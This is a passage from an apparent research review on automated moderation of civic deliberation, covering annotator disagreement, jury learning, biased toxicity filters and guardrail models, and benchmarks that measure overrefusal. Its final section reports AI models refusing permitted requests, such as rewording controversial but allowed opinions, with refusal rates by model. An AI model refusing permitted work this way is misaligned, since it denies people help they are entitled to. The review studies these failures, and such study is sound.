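*PerspectiveMod* (Vecchi, Falk and colleagues, 2025) provides the most relevant evidence for deliberation tools. The study used 225 comments from RegulationRoom, a civic platform with professional moderators, and ChangeMyView, a debate forum on Reddit. Five experts, including people from a civic platform and from ChangeMyView's moderation team, judged whether each comment needed moderation. Crowdworkers, who had completed two tutorials on moderation, judged the same comments.

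The experts agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict (kappa = 0.055). If each expert flagged a quarter of the comments, two of them would agree on 62.5 percent of comments by chance and about 65 percent with this kappa. Among the crowdworkers, kappa ranged from −0.095 to 0.221 across batches. The experts generally flagged fewer than 30 percent of comments, while some crowdworkers flagged up to 90 percent, so a host could triple the number of flagged comments by choosing different reviewers.

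"Moderation" in this study included helping an author to clarify a point or inviting other views, so these figures don't show that experts disagree about deletion. One expert mostly wanted to keep discussions on topic, while others put more weight on broadening them or on policing behaviour. Two experts could disagree about whether a comment needed moderation even though both would have left it up. A third of the annotators flagged a proposal for a city car-sharing service, though few of them can have thought it abusive. By contrast, 92 percent flagged a comment that accused another user of "stubbornly insisting" that an insult wasn't one.

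The crowdworkers also rated each comment's qualities, such as respect and accuracy. After accounting for these ratings, Vecchi and colleagues found that differences between crowdworkers explained about 54 percent of the remaining variation in decisions about whether to intervene, while differences between comments explained about 1 percent. So even people who saw the same faults in a comment had different thresholds for intervening. They were particularly divided over comments telling another user to follow the rules. Crowdworkers who cared about clear and fair moderation tended to see these comments as helpful, while others saw a reason to intervene.

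### Users, software and professionals at a news site

In *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, Barnoy (2026) studied opinions about removal more directly, using the news portal AOL. Software from OpenWeb either publishes an AOL comment at once and has a person check it afterwards, or holds it until a person approves it. Paid moderators make the final decision. Barnoy compared the software's and the moderators' decisions with the opinions of 863 registered users, who made 8,588 decisions about ten real comments. Two comments involved violence, two hate speech, two personal attacks, two sexual explicitness and two doxxing (exposing someone's private information).

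Users would have published the comments 66 percent of the time. The software leaned towards publishing 70 percent, and the professionals published 50 percent. Users and software disagreed a good deal over individual comments, despite their similar totals. The kappa for software and professionals in the table is calculated from Barnoy's counts.

| Who is compared | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
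| Users and software | 65% | 0.19 |
| Users and professionals | 54% | 0.09 |
| Software and professionals | 60% (six of ten comments) | 0.20 |

The professionals disagreed with the software on both hate-speech comments. They blocked one that the software had published and approved one that it had held.

When users chose to keep a comment, the most common reason was that it wasn't toxic (38 percent). Almost as many (35 percent) chose or wrote something like "toxic but not enough to justify removal", and 8 percent appealed to free speech. Users kept comments they considered toxic but not toxic enough to remove in nearly 2,000 decisions, compared with 2,910 decisions to remove. This is a problem for any host whose filter was trained on answers to the question "Is this comment toxic?" If the filter removes whatever people call toxic, it will remove comments that many of those people would leave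 up.

Users who wanted the same comment removed often gave different reasons. They named one of the five kinds of violation in 84 percent of decisions to remove, but in only 61 percent of those cases was it the kind the comment was meant to represent. Agreement on removal is therefore not enough for a host that must tell an author which rule the comment broke, as many European hosts must.

Ten comments are too few to show which kinds of abuse people tolerate. Users would have published doxxing 84 percent of the time and hate speech 54 percent of the time, but their rates for the two violent comments differed about as much, at 82 and 51 percent. Users saw each comment without the article, the thread or the author's name. That matters most for doxxing, because a reader who doesn't know whose address a comment reveals can hardly judge the danger. The users were unpaid volunteers in a survey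 run by OpenWeb, which also supplied the data, so their tolerance may not be typical.

The survey also asked users what should happen to a comment, which is a different question from whether it broke AOL's rules. *Web(er) of Hate* distinguishes descriptive labelling, which records people's own judgements, from prescriptive labelling, which asks everyone to apply one definition. Majority votes make more sense for prescriptive labelling, because the annotators are meant to reach the same answer. The professionals at AOL had a policy to enforce and legal risks to consider, so some of their disagreement with users may be about what the rules should be. A host can reduce disagreement about what a rule means by writing it more clearly, but clearer wording won't resolve disagreement about whether the rule is good.

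### Disputes between moderators on Reddit

Moderation logs can show how often moderators overrule each other at work, which surveys leave open. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied five years of public logs from 24 Reddit forums, most of them political or controversial. The logs contain 4.3 million approvals and removals by volunteer moderators and bots. They call a case disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, took opposing actions on it. Actions on disputed cases make up 13.5 percent of all actions.

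In 93 percent of cases where a bot acted first and a person last, a person's approval directly followed a bot's removal. Many of the bots matched keywords. One removed a comment that contained "entrenched" because its filter for transgender topics looked for "tren". Another caught a user's joke about being a "fellow europoor" because "europoor" was on a list of racist terms. In political forums, a filter for insults removed the comment "I'm scrolling comments like an idiot", and moderators rarely reversed removals of that kind. Counts of disputed cases miss wrongful removals that nobody disputes.

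The 93 percent is not the bots' error rate, because it omits every removal that people confirmed or never looked at. A case counts as disputed only if it includes opposing actions, and bots nearly always start by removing, so a person who disagrees with a bot is almost always restoring something. Some approvals also have little to do with disagreement. At least one forum held back all comments by default for people to approve later, and moderators sometimes removed a whole thread and then reinstated it. The 13.5 percent could equally understate disagreement, because most comments never get a second opinion.

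The logs end in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so we can learn little from them about filters that use current language models. Such models should make fewer mistakes like the one with "entrenched". Alipour and colleagues tested six language models by giving them a forum's description and rules along with a comment. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5, the best model scored 0.61 on undisputed human decisions but only 0.51 on disputes between people.

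Stronger models have appeared since, but understanding comments better may not help them much with disputed cases. The researchers counted the last action as the correct one, and when two moderators disagree, that action may depend more on who the moderators are than on the comment. Moderators who reversed a colleague's decision had served an average of 51 days longer than that colleague. The researchers interpret this as experienced moderators correcting less experienced ones, but it could also be because newer moderators are reluctant to overrule senior ones.

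Among the disputed comments were many complaints about the moderators themselves and their rules, much like the shopkeeper's complaint about the council.

### Choosing whose judgement counts

Some disagreement follows social and political lines. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that annotators' ethnicity is linked to sharp splits over toxicity and hate speech in nearly all the datasets it examines. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), conservative crowdworkers were more likely than others to label American election posts as hate speech, although the link between ideology and labels was weak.

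Group membership still predicts an individual's decisions poorly. Gordon and colleagues tried to predict individual annotators' ratings of toxicity on a scale from 0 to 4. A standard filter, which predicts the same rating for every annotator, was wrong by 0.90 points on average. Adding annotators' groups, such as race, gender and politics, reduced the error to 0.81, and also adding their past ratings reduced it to 0.61. In the other studies, too, demographic traits explained little of how crowdworkers moderated or whether AOL's users sided with the software or the professionals.

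Jury learning, proposed by Gordon and colleagues, therefore models each person separately. It uses a dataset in which 17,280 annotators rated 107,620 social media comments, with five annotators per comment. A model trained on these ratings predicts how each annotator would rate a new comment.

The host then chooses who should sit on a jury of, say, twelve. Stanford HAI's *Who Decides?* (2022) gives the example of a forum for parents whose moderator reserves eight seats for parents and half the seats for women. The software draws 100 juries at random from the annotators who fit the description. It averages the predicted ratings within each jury and takes the median of the 100 averages as the verdict. A verdict of 1 ("slightly toxic") or more counts as toxic. The host can also see how many juries would have decided differently.

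For example, suppose the model predicts that left-wing annotators would give the profane demand to stop immigration an average of 1.6, and right-wing annotators 0.6. A jury with six of each averages 1.1, so the comment is judged toxic. With eight right-wing and four left-wing jurors, the average is 0.93 and the comment stays up. The software can search for the smallest change in the jury's makeup that would reverse a verdict. If replacing two jurors is enough, the host might reasonably send the comment to a person for review.

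Gordon and colleagues asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for an imaginary platform, and analysed the juries that 16 of them designed. The share of non-white jurors was 2.9 times the share among the original annotators, and the juries reversed about 14 percent of a standard filter's decisions. Annotators had disagreed more than usual about the comments in those decisions. However, some reversals may be due to the new model rather than the new juries, because the model predicted the average rating of an ordinary group of annotators more accurately than the standard filter did.

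Somebody still has to choose the jury, and can choose it to get a particular result. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a practitioner who selects racist jurors will get a racist model. This kind of skew can also happen without bad intentions. Three of the moderators said they had given groups more or less say based partly on what they expected those groups to find toxic. A city that wants its hostel built could give critics of immigration less say, and the resulting filter would still look like the considered judgement of twelve residents.

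The researchers reply that every filter trained on people's labels already has a jury, though usually nobody chose it. The annotators in their dataset were 74 percent white, and a host using an ordinary filter trained on it would have no reason to notice. Once a jury's composition is an explicit choice, people can argue about it. The researchers recommend that organisations publish their juries and let anyone test how a different one would have decided. They compare this to the American rule that lets a party in a trial object when the other side removes jurors for an impermissible reason.

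This is a good reply, but it depends on the host publishing the jury. The host can also only choose jurors by traits that somebody recorded. The dataset includes race, politics, education and whether a person has children, but not whether they are a migrant, so the city couldn't reserve a seat for people like those in the hostel. More datasets now describe their annotators, and *Beyond Consensus* (2026) lists one from Indonesia that records disability, religion and presidential vote. But a host would still rely on predictions about strangers who have never seen the consultation.

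A well-chosen jury can also rule against an unpopular opinion. If its verdict on "Immigration should stop" is 1 or more, the filter will remove the comment, even though the city's rules allow it. Changing the jurors might keep that comment up. But the annotators were asked how toxic comments seemed to them, and the city needs to know whether a comment breaks its rules. To find that out, it would have to give annotators the rules and collect new labels.

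## Whose acceptable speech do automated filters remove?

Suppose a city receives 10,000 comments about the Harbour Street hostel. Two hundred are abusive, and the city's filter catches 180 of them. Of the 9,800 acceptable comments, 980 express a minority opinion. The filter wrongly flags 6 percent of those and 2 percent of the rest. If the city deletes everything the filter flags, it loses 59 acceptable comments that express the minority opinion and 176 that don't. Of its 415 removals, 235 (57 percent) are wrongful. Comments expressing the minority opinion make up a tenth of the acceptable comments but a quarter of the wrongful removals.

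The rates are invented, but even a good filter can produce this result. This one classifies 97 percent of the comments correctly, a figure its vendor could truthfully advertise. Most of its removals are wrongful because acceptable comments outnumber abusive ones by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among them adds up to more comments than all the abuse. In a more civil consultation, with 50 abusive comments instead of 200 and the same error rates, the share of removals that are wrongful would rise to 84 percent. Real deliberations may well be closer to that, since few posts in Engaged California's wildfire round needed moderation.

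Researchers usually report a filter's false positive rate, which is the share of acceptable comments that it flags. The share of removals that are mistakes also depends on how common abuse is, so a host can only find it by checking its own removals. To find out whom the errors affect most, the host has to calculate the false positive rate separately for each group or opinion.

### Perspective API and its replacements

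Google's Perspective API was the standard toxicity filter for most of the past decade. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project to a meeting between Jigsaw, the Google unit that built it, and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. Jigsaw wanted to stop abuse from driving people out of conversations. Perspective scores comments from 0 to 1, and a host's software can use the score to warn authors before they post, sort comments for moderators, or publish low-scoring comments without review.

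Perspective's score is easy to misread because Jigsaw scaled it against a dataset in which half the texts were toxic (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026, *Bye Bye Perspective API*). Suppose that four in five texts with a score of 0.8 were toxic in that dataset. In the city's consultation, where one comment in 50 is abusive, only about one in 13 comments with that score would be abusive, even if the abusive and acceptable comments were just like those in the dataset. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so a threat at the end of a long submission would not have affected the score.

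Jigsaw's early tests found that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" received high toxicity scores. Words for a group often appear in abuse directed at that group, so a filter can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of abuse. Jigsaw published the finding and ran a public competition to reduce the problem.

A filter can also learn to react to a dialect. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap and colleagues found that annotators of several widely used datasets had labelled tweets in African American English as toxic more often than other tweets. Models trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to label such tweets offensive. Annotators became less likely to label them offensive when the researchers told them a tweet's probable dialect, so at least some of the models' bias came from the annotators. Later studies found that Perspective over-flagged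 the dialect too, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that outsiders can't explain why, because Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were.

Jigsaw also retrained the model without publishing a record of the changes. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49 percent. A host that kept the same threshold would have unintentionally become much more lenient.

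Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hosts that relied on Perspective have to choose a replacement, and some replacements have the same faults. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and, according to its documentation, scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name customers use. Meta's Llama Guard lets the host supply its own definition of harm, which fits a deliberation better but makes the host responsible for wording the definition and keeping track of versions.

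### How commercial services treat acceptable comments

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues audited five commercial moderation services for *Lost in Moderation* (2025), sending them five million queries between March and August 2024. One of their four datasets consisted of comments from news sites. The first two columns of figures below come from the audit, and the last applies its error rates to a consultation in which 2 percent of comments are hateful.

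| Service | Acceptable comments flagged | Hateful comments missed | Wrongful share of removals at 2% hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 67% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 80% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 92% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4% | 28.1% | 93% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 97% |

Half of the comments in the test were hateful, so the researchers' accuracy figures look much better than those in the last column. The test was also easier than real moderation because it left out comments the annotators disagreed on. But a host can raise its threshold to reduce wrongful removals, and the companies may have improved their services since 2024.

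The errors affected some kinds of speech more than others. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400 sentences about Jewish people in ToxiGen, a dataset of partly machine-written sentences about minority groups, although only 200 of them were hateful. The researchers measured how much each word contributed to the scores and found that the services often relied on group names such as "black". The services also tended to flag counter-speech, in which people quote or echo abuse in order to oppose it. The hostel resident who reports that a man called her subhuman could easily lose her comment this way.

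Automated filters often missed politely worded hatred. Perspective wrongly flagged just 1.2 percent of the acceptable sentences in ToxiGen, but it missed 75 percent of the hateful ones, few of which contain slurs. A host that chose Perspective for its low rate of wrongful removal would have left up most of this hatred.

### The 2026 audit of pretraining filters and guardrail models

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) reports an audit of seven systems, using sentences from a public archive of web pages. Four are pretraining filters, which developers use to discard text before training a language model. Hatebase is a list of slurs, Shutterstock is a list of sexual terms, and Dolma and HateBERT are trained classifiers. The other three, Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, are guardrail models, which label text as safe or unsafe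 while a product is in use.

A host could run a guardrail model on comments. The host would not run a pretraining filter itself, but its language model may contain less information about a group if the developer filtered out much of the text that mentions that group.

| System | Flagged, cisgender mention | Flagged, transgender mention |
|---|---|---|
| Hatebase | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Shutterstock | 48.5% | 76.8% |
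| Dolma | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

All of these sentences had set off at least one pretraining filter, so the rates for ordinary text would be far lower. The comparison between the columns is more informative. Shutterstock and all three guardrail models flagged mentions of transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender (non-transgender) people, and mentions of women more often than mentions of men.

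The guardrail models agreed with the Shutterstock list of sexual words more than with any other filter. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.50 for MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard and 0.25 for Llama Guard. The list ignores context, so this suggests that the models react to much the same words even though they can read whole sentences. Some overlap is expected, though, because Qwen3Guard has a category for sexual content.

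The audit compared different sentences rather than swapping the identity within the same sentence. If web pages that mention transgender people include more pornography, some of the gap reflects what the pages are about. Llama Guard flagged 96 percent of sentences that mentioned Central America, against 26 percent of the others, but a rate that extreme could come from a batch of near-identical pages.

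Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and said which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5 percent of those the pretraining filters had flagged and 91.3 percent of those the guardrail models had flagged. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters and guardrail models disagreed, where at least one system had to be mistaken, so these percentages can't be taken as error rates for the systems' decisions in general. The students also disagreed about 15 percent of the sentences. They were asked about removing a document from training data, and might have removed more from a public consultation, where an advertisement for escorts would be spam.

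Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for text whose safety depends on the context or on the policy in force. It gave this label to a description of how doctors examine warts, which it classed under unethical acts. The audit counted "controversial" as unsafe in its main results, so the 68.3 percent in the table includes both labels. A host could instead publish comments labelled safe, hold those labelled unsafe and have a person read the rest. But Alibaba's training determines which subjects count as controversial. If one side's comments receive the label more often, those comments will take longer to appear, and in a live discussion, holding them for an hour has much the same effect as deleting them.

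### Filters that react to "you"

Language models used as filters are also biased against second-person words, which matters particularly in a discussion. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, used Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's current smaller models, to label 1.25 million comments from news sites. Among comments that crowdworkers considered non-toxic, the model flagged 12 percent of those without the word "you" and 51 percent of those with four or more second-person words. A single crowdworker flagged 6 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second. The model labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

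People use "you" when they answer each other, which is what a host wants. Of the non-toxic comments that started a thread, 23 percent contained a second-person word, compared with 61 percent of those six or more replies down. Mistaken removals could fall most heavily on people with unpopular opinions, because a lone opponent of the hostel who answers ten supporters will write "you" more often than any of them. Yue and Vance didn't test this, but a host could check it in its own records.

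All seven language models in the study over-flagged comments containing "you", and showing Haiku the comment that the author was answering didn't remove the bias. A good overall agreement score wouldn't rule out the bias either. Yue and Vance prove that even with a kappa of 0.9, a model's labels could show toxicity rising as threads get deeper while the human labels show it falling. In the main experiment, the models were asked whether comments were toxic, so a model that received a host's own rules might do better. This bias is less of a risk for Polis, which has no replies.

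### From identities to opinions

A filter can be biased against mentions of a group without being biased against a particular opinion about the group. For example, a filter that reacts to the word "transgender" may wrongly flag "Transgender women should be allowed in the women's shelter" and "Transgender women should not be allowed in the women's shelter" at the same high rate. The viewpoint gap, which is the difference in removal rate between opposed opinions expressed in the same form, would then be zero, but people on both sides would still struggle to discuss the subject.

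Bias against a word can turn into bias against an opinion if one side uses the word more. This happened with the keyword lists in *Tabak* and *Krasno*, where critics of animal research were most likely to write "torture". A higher flag rate for transgender mentions can't show whether a language model is biased against an opinion in a debate about shelters.

In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, annotators wanted to keep 54 sentences because they expressed a political viewpoint. One accused the Democratic Party of using asylum as a pretext to bring in foreigners and gain voters. None of the pretraining filters flagged it, but all three guardrail models classified it as unsafe. On sentences that no pretraining filter had flagged, 23 percent of Qwen3Guard's unsafe verdicts were in the category "politically sensitive". A deliberation consists largely of politically sensitive text, so a host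 would want to switch that category off. But the researchers didn't test an equally harsh accusation against Republicans, so it's unclear whether the models flagged the sentence for its political opinion or for the harshness of its accusation.

Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, studied partisan bias by giving models political personas. They had six open models answer a political questionnaire while playing each of 200,000 invented people, and chose the 400 most extreme personas for each model. The models then labelled hateful and harmless content in those roles. Overall accuracy hardly varied with the persona, but the number of texts flagged did. Llama 3.1 70B flagged 37 percent of statements when it played economically left-wing, socially libertarian people and 32 percent when it played right-wing, authoritarian ones. On hateful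 statements about political groups, models tended to treat attacks on the persona's own side as more harmful than attacks on the other side.

This shows that a prompt can make a model moderate in a partisan way, and that an accuracy test wouldn't reveal it. A host that tells its model to act as "a progressive community organiser" or "a patriotic town clerk" to set a friendly tone may also make its moderation partisan. The result doesn't show that the same models favour a side without a persona. Feng and colleagues (2023), whose work Civelli and colleagues summarise, come closer to that question. They found that models pick up political leanings from their training data, and that these leanings affect how well the models detect hate speech against different groups. This finding is again about groups, and the models were much older than those a host would use now.

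*Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (2025), a report from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), calls many platforms' dependence on a few models an "algorithmic monoculture". The 2026 audit suggests the uniformity isn't complete. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well (kappa of 0.60), but Llama Guard agreed with each of them only about half as much. A second model from a different family might therefore catch some of the first one's mistakes. ECNL thinks language models are better suited to giving such second opinions, explaining decisions or speeding up appeals than to removing content.

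### Rules about civility and clutter

Even a filter trained on unbiased data could favour some speakers. In *AI Within Online Discussions*, Carstens and Friess (2024) argue that developers have reduced good deliberation to argumentative structure and the absence of rude words, both of which software can detect. People with more education find it easier to supply both. Developers usually look for unfairness by checking whether the training data were skewed, but a filter could apply its standard of civility consistently and still exclude people who never learned to write that way. Carstens and Friess consider ignoring such a predictable effect a form of "objectionable indifference".

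Their argument extends Young's and Sanders's criticism of deliberation to software, but it is not a measurement. *Can AI Gauge Deliberative Quality?* (Frey, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) provides some figures from German-language comments about climate change on X. It reports that language models can reliably detect storytelling and emotion as well as civility and reasoning. The best-suited model was applied to 64,223 comments and rated those by public speakers as mostly civil, rational and constructive. Other users were ruder and expressed more negative emotion, but they also joked more and engaged more with each other.

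The study answers part of the objection by showing that software can recognise testimony, so developers no longer have that reason to ignore it. A host could use such a model to keep a story about a night in the hostel from ranking below a tidy argument. The results also give some support to Carstens and Friess, since a filter that rewarded only civility and reasoning would have favoured public speakers over everyone else. However, the comparison doesn't involve education, and detecting stories doesn't help the people who tell them unless the host gives stories some weight.

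Hosts also remove comments for reasons unrelated to abuse. Bhatia and Sukthankar (2024), in *Moderating Democratic Discourse with LLMs*, tested whether the language model Mixtral could apply the Polis rules against spam, duplicates and statements that contain several ideas. They gave it 1,648 statements from five real conversations in Kentucky and New Zealand and compared its decisions with those of the human moderators. Few other tests use material from a deliberation tool.

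With the simplest prompt, the model rejected 6 percent of the statements that moderators had accepted. The researchers call that rate low and recommend using the model to assist human moderators. But its F1 score was only 0.24 out of a possible 1. F1 combines the share of the model's rejections that are right with the share of the moderators' rejections that it finds.

Moderators of the Kentucky conversation had accepted 607 statements and rejected 289. With a false positive rate of 6 percent, the model wrongly rejected about 36 of the accepted statements, and its F1 score of 0.26 implies that it correctly rejected only about 49 others. Roughly two in five of its rejections would therefore have gone against the host's decision, while about 240 statements that the host didn't want would have stayed in. A more detailed prompt with seven categories cut the false positive rate across the five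 conversations to 2 percent, but F1 fell to 0.08 because the model then rejected hardly anything.

Mixtral, a 2023 model, read one statement at a time, so it couldn't tell whether someone had already made the same point. A current model that read the whole conversation would probably do much better. Bhatia and Sukthankar give a good reason for leniency on Polis. Participants can vote down a bad statement that gets through, but they will probably never see a good one that the model rejects. The test didn't measure whether the wrongly rejected statements came more often from one side.

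### When a perfect filter can exist

Some of these errors come from old models or careless thresholds, which raises the question of whether better engineering could eliminate them all. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) proves exactly when a perfect guardrail on a language model's outputs is possible. The proof assumes that the model can produce any finite text and that the policy is a definite set of forbidden texts. A perfect guardrail is a program that blocks every text in the set and passes every other one. It exists if and only if the policy is decidable, which means that some algorithm always finishes and correctly determines whether a text is in the set.

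One direction of the proof holds because an algorithm that decides the policy can serve as a perfect guardrail. For the other, suppose a perfect guardrail exists. The model can produce every text, so a search through its prompts will eventually find one that produces the text in question, and the guardrail's classification of that output determines whether the text complies with the policy. If the policy is undecidable, any guardrail must be wrong about infinitely many texts, because a programmer could fix a finite number of errors with a list of exceptions and make the guardrail perfect.

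A program can perfectly enforce a ban on certain phrases, which is decidable, but not a ban on false statements of arithmetic, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The infinitely many texts a guardrail gets wrong may almost never occur in practice, so their number doesn't determine how often the guardrail errs. For any pattern of use and any error rate above zero, some guardrail blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks permitted texts less often than that rate.

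The theorem also doesn't apply when outputs have a maximum length. There are then only finitely many possible texts, so in principle a filter could use a complete list of the forbidden ones. The same is true of participants' comments if the comment box has a length limit, as it does on Polis. A vendor therefore can't cite the theorem to excuse a filter that flags 6 percent of one side's acceptable comments. The host's greater difficulty is that people disagree about which comments belong on the list.

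Amer and colleagues recommend that a policy state which errors it allows, how often, and who reviews them. The city could promise to remove no more than one in 200 acceptable comments from each side, and name the person who checks. In the consultation of 10,000 comments, that would reduce wrongful removals from 235 to at most 49.

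## How is overrefusal measured, and does it fall harder on some opinions?

Hosts use language models to filter, reword, translate and summarise comments, and a model can refuse to do the last three. Suppose an opponent of the Harbour Street hostel asks the city's tool to make this comment clearer: "The hostel should close because it's killing trade on our street." If the model replies that it can't help with content about a vulnerable group, it has refused a request that the city's rules allow.

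Overrefusal is the refusal of a request that was acceptable under the stated policy. Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, measure how often it happens:

overrefusal rate = (acceptable requests refused) / (all acceptable requests)

Overrefusal corresponds to a filter's false positive rate. The measured rate depends on who decides what is acceptable and what counts as a refusal, and researchers have mostly made those decisions with chatbots in mind. None of the work below tested a deliberation tool.

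### How a benchmark is built

Models rarely refuse ordinary requests, so a random sample would reveal little about overrefusal. Benchmark designers instead collect acceptable requests that look risky. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, was the first benchmark devoted to overrefusal. Its 250 handwritten safe prompts contain words or topics that models associate with harm. Pu and colleagues give an example in the same style: "How can I kill time on a long flight?"

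*OR-Bench* (2024), by Cui and colleagues, automated the writing of prompts and produced 80,000. *aiXamine* (2025), a paper on a platform for testing models, explains the process. One language model wrote toxic requests and turned each into five safe ones that might still provoke a refusal. Three other models then voted on whether each new request was safe. If they voted that it wasn't, another model answered it, and the request was still included if the three judged the answer safe. This rule corrects for overcautious judges, but it may also let in some harmful requests, because a model can answer a harmful request safely by being evasive.

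On acceptable prompts alone, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. Benchmarks therefore need harmful requests as controls. *OR-Bench* compares each model's refusals of safe prompts with its refusals of toxic ones. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, a test of biology requests, use a single number called Youden's J:

J = (share of harmful requests refused) − (share of acceptable requests refused)

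A model that refuses 90 percent of harmful requests and 10 percent of acceptable ones has a J of 0.8. A model that answers everything or refuses everything has a J of 0.

Measuring overrefusal also requires deciding which responses are refusals. The simplest method is to search for stock phrases such as "I am sorry" or "I cannot". *Think Before Refusal* (2025) combines a phrase list with human review, because a model acting as judge might refuse to answer. Tests of a deliberation tool would need that human review, because the list includes "I don't" and "I do not" and would therefore match a successfully reworded comment such as "I do not think the hostel should stay open".

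Pu and colleagues identified refusals by matching stock phrases in the obvious cases and using a language model, GPT-4o-mini, for the rest. Two of them checked 500 responses by hand. Of the responses that the automatic method labelled as refusals, 94 percent were refusals, and the method correctly identified 91 percent of all actual refusals.

*I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2023), an early study of ChatGPT, found that responses fall on a smooth continuum from compliance to refusal. Some later benchmarks therefore use more than two labels. For example, *Automatic Pseudo-Harmful Prompt Generation for Evaluating False Refusals in Large Language Models* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) separates full refusals from partial ones, in which the model declines and then answers anyway.

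### Controversial requests and model-specific prompts

An and colleagues also doubted that every request is either harmless or harmful. They labelled the 3,260 prompts in their dataset, PHTest, by hand. They labelled 2,069 as harmless because the person asking would usually have innocent intentions. They labelled the other 1,191 as controversial, either because OpenAI's and Meta's published content rules didn't settle the matter or because there was a real chance that the person meant harm. They expect such cases to arise on topics including abortion, religion and the limits of free speech.

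Refusing a harmless prompt is arguably a bug, while refusing a controversial one may reflect a developer's preference. Refusals of harmless prompts, such as questions about killing mosquitoes, can also fall by more than refusals of controversial ones, such as questions about abortion. Claude 2.1 refused 70 percent of the harmless prompts and 87 percent of the controversial ones, while its successor, Claude 3 Sonnet, refused 34 and 62 percent. Both models are long out of date.

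A host can't leave the handling of controversial requests to the developer. A city that asks residents about abortion clinics or migrant hostels has already decided that it wants controversial opinions that follow its rules. If the model refuses to reword such an opinion, that is overrefusal under the city's policy, even if the developer intended the refusal. A benchmark of clearly harmless prompts would underestimate overrefusal here, because most of a deliberation could consist of the controversial requests it leaves out.

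Fixed lists of prompts also go out of date, partly because developers may train new models on them. Pu and colleagues therefore generated separate prompts for each of 25 models. For each one, they trained a small model to predict its refusals. Giving less weight to common words, they calculated which words contributed most to the predictions and had GPT-4o-mini write harmless requests containing those words. The benchmark, OverBench, has 450,000 prompts.

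Models from the same family tended to react to the same words. Qwen and Gemma models often reacted to "sneak" and to the fragment "ians", which presumably comes from words such as "Christians" and "Asians". If so, harmless comments that mention a group of people are at greater risk of being refused. But some of the text the predictions were based on came from ToxiGen, a dataset of sentences about minority groups, so group names may matter less in other material.

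OverBench can't show how often a model refuses in ordinary use, because its prompts are meant to provoke refusals. It also doesn't analyze justified refusals, so a model that answered everything would get the best score.

### Models in 2026

Some recent models still overrefuse heavily. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models scored 98 to 99 percent for safety but answered only 78 to 84 percent of benign borderline prompts. Across all the models it tested, those that scored higher for safety tended to overrefuse more. The rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the models in the same order.

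Even so, the trade-off isn't the same for every model. Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models the same biology prompts in May 2026, and refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent. Some prompts concerned dangerous pathogens, so these rates don't measure overrefusal alone. xAI's Grok 4.20 was best at telling risky requests from benign ones, with a J of 0.79, although it ranked seventh in refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65 percent lower than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at detecting risky requests, so switching to a newer model can make refusals less accurate.

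A model's refusals also depend on how the host sets it up. Weidener and colleagues tested 36 of their prompts with four alternative wordings of the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each request. The refusal rates of two Anthropic models varied by at most 7 percentage points, while those of three other companies' models varied by 27 to 87 points. In the main test, nearly all of Anthropic's refusals cited safety policy in much the same way. The researchers suspect this was caused by the service through which they reached the models, rather than by the models themselves. A host should therefore test with its own instructions and through the same service participants will use.

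### Requests to criticise a government

In March 2026 the Oversight Board sent seven kinds of political request to ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The requests concerned leaders and institutions in ten jurisdictions. Five of them (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or hardly enforce them. The Board repeated every request five times and collected 13,524 responses.

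| Request | Refused, permissive jurisdictions | Refused, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Write a critical protest flyer or a satirical limerick | 14% | 34% |
| Give a yes-or-no opinion on a leader or institution | 41% | 41% |
| Justify violence, or depict or endorse it in satire | 94% | 92% |

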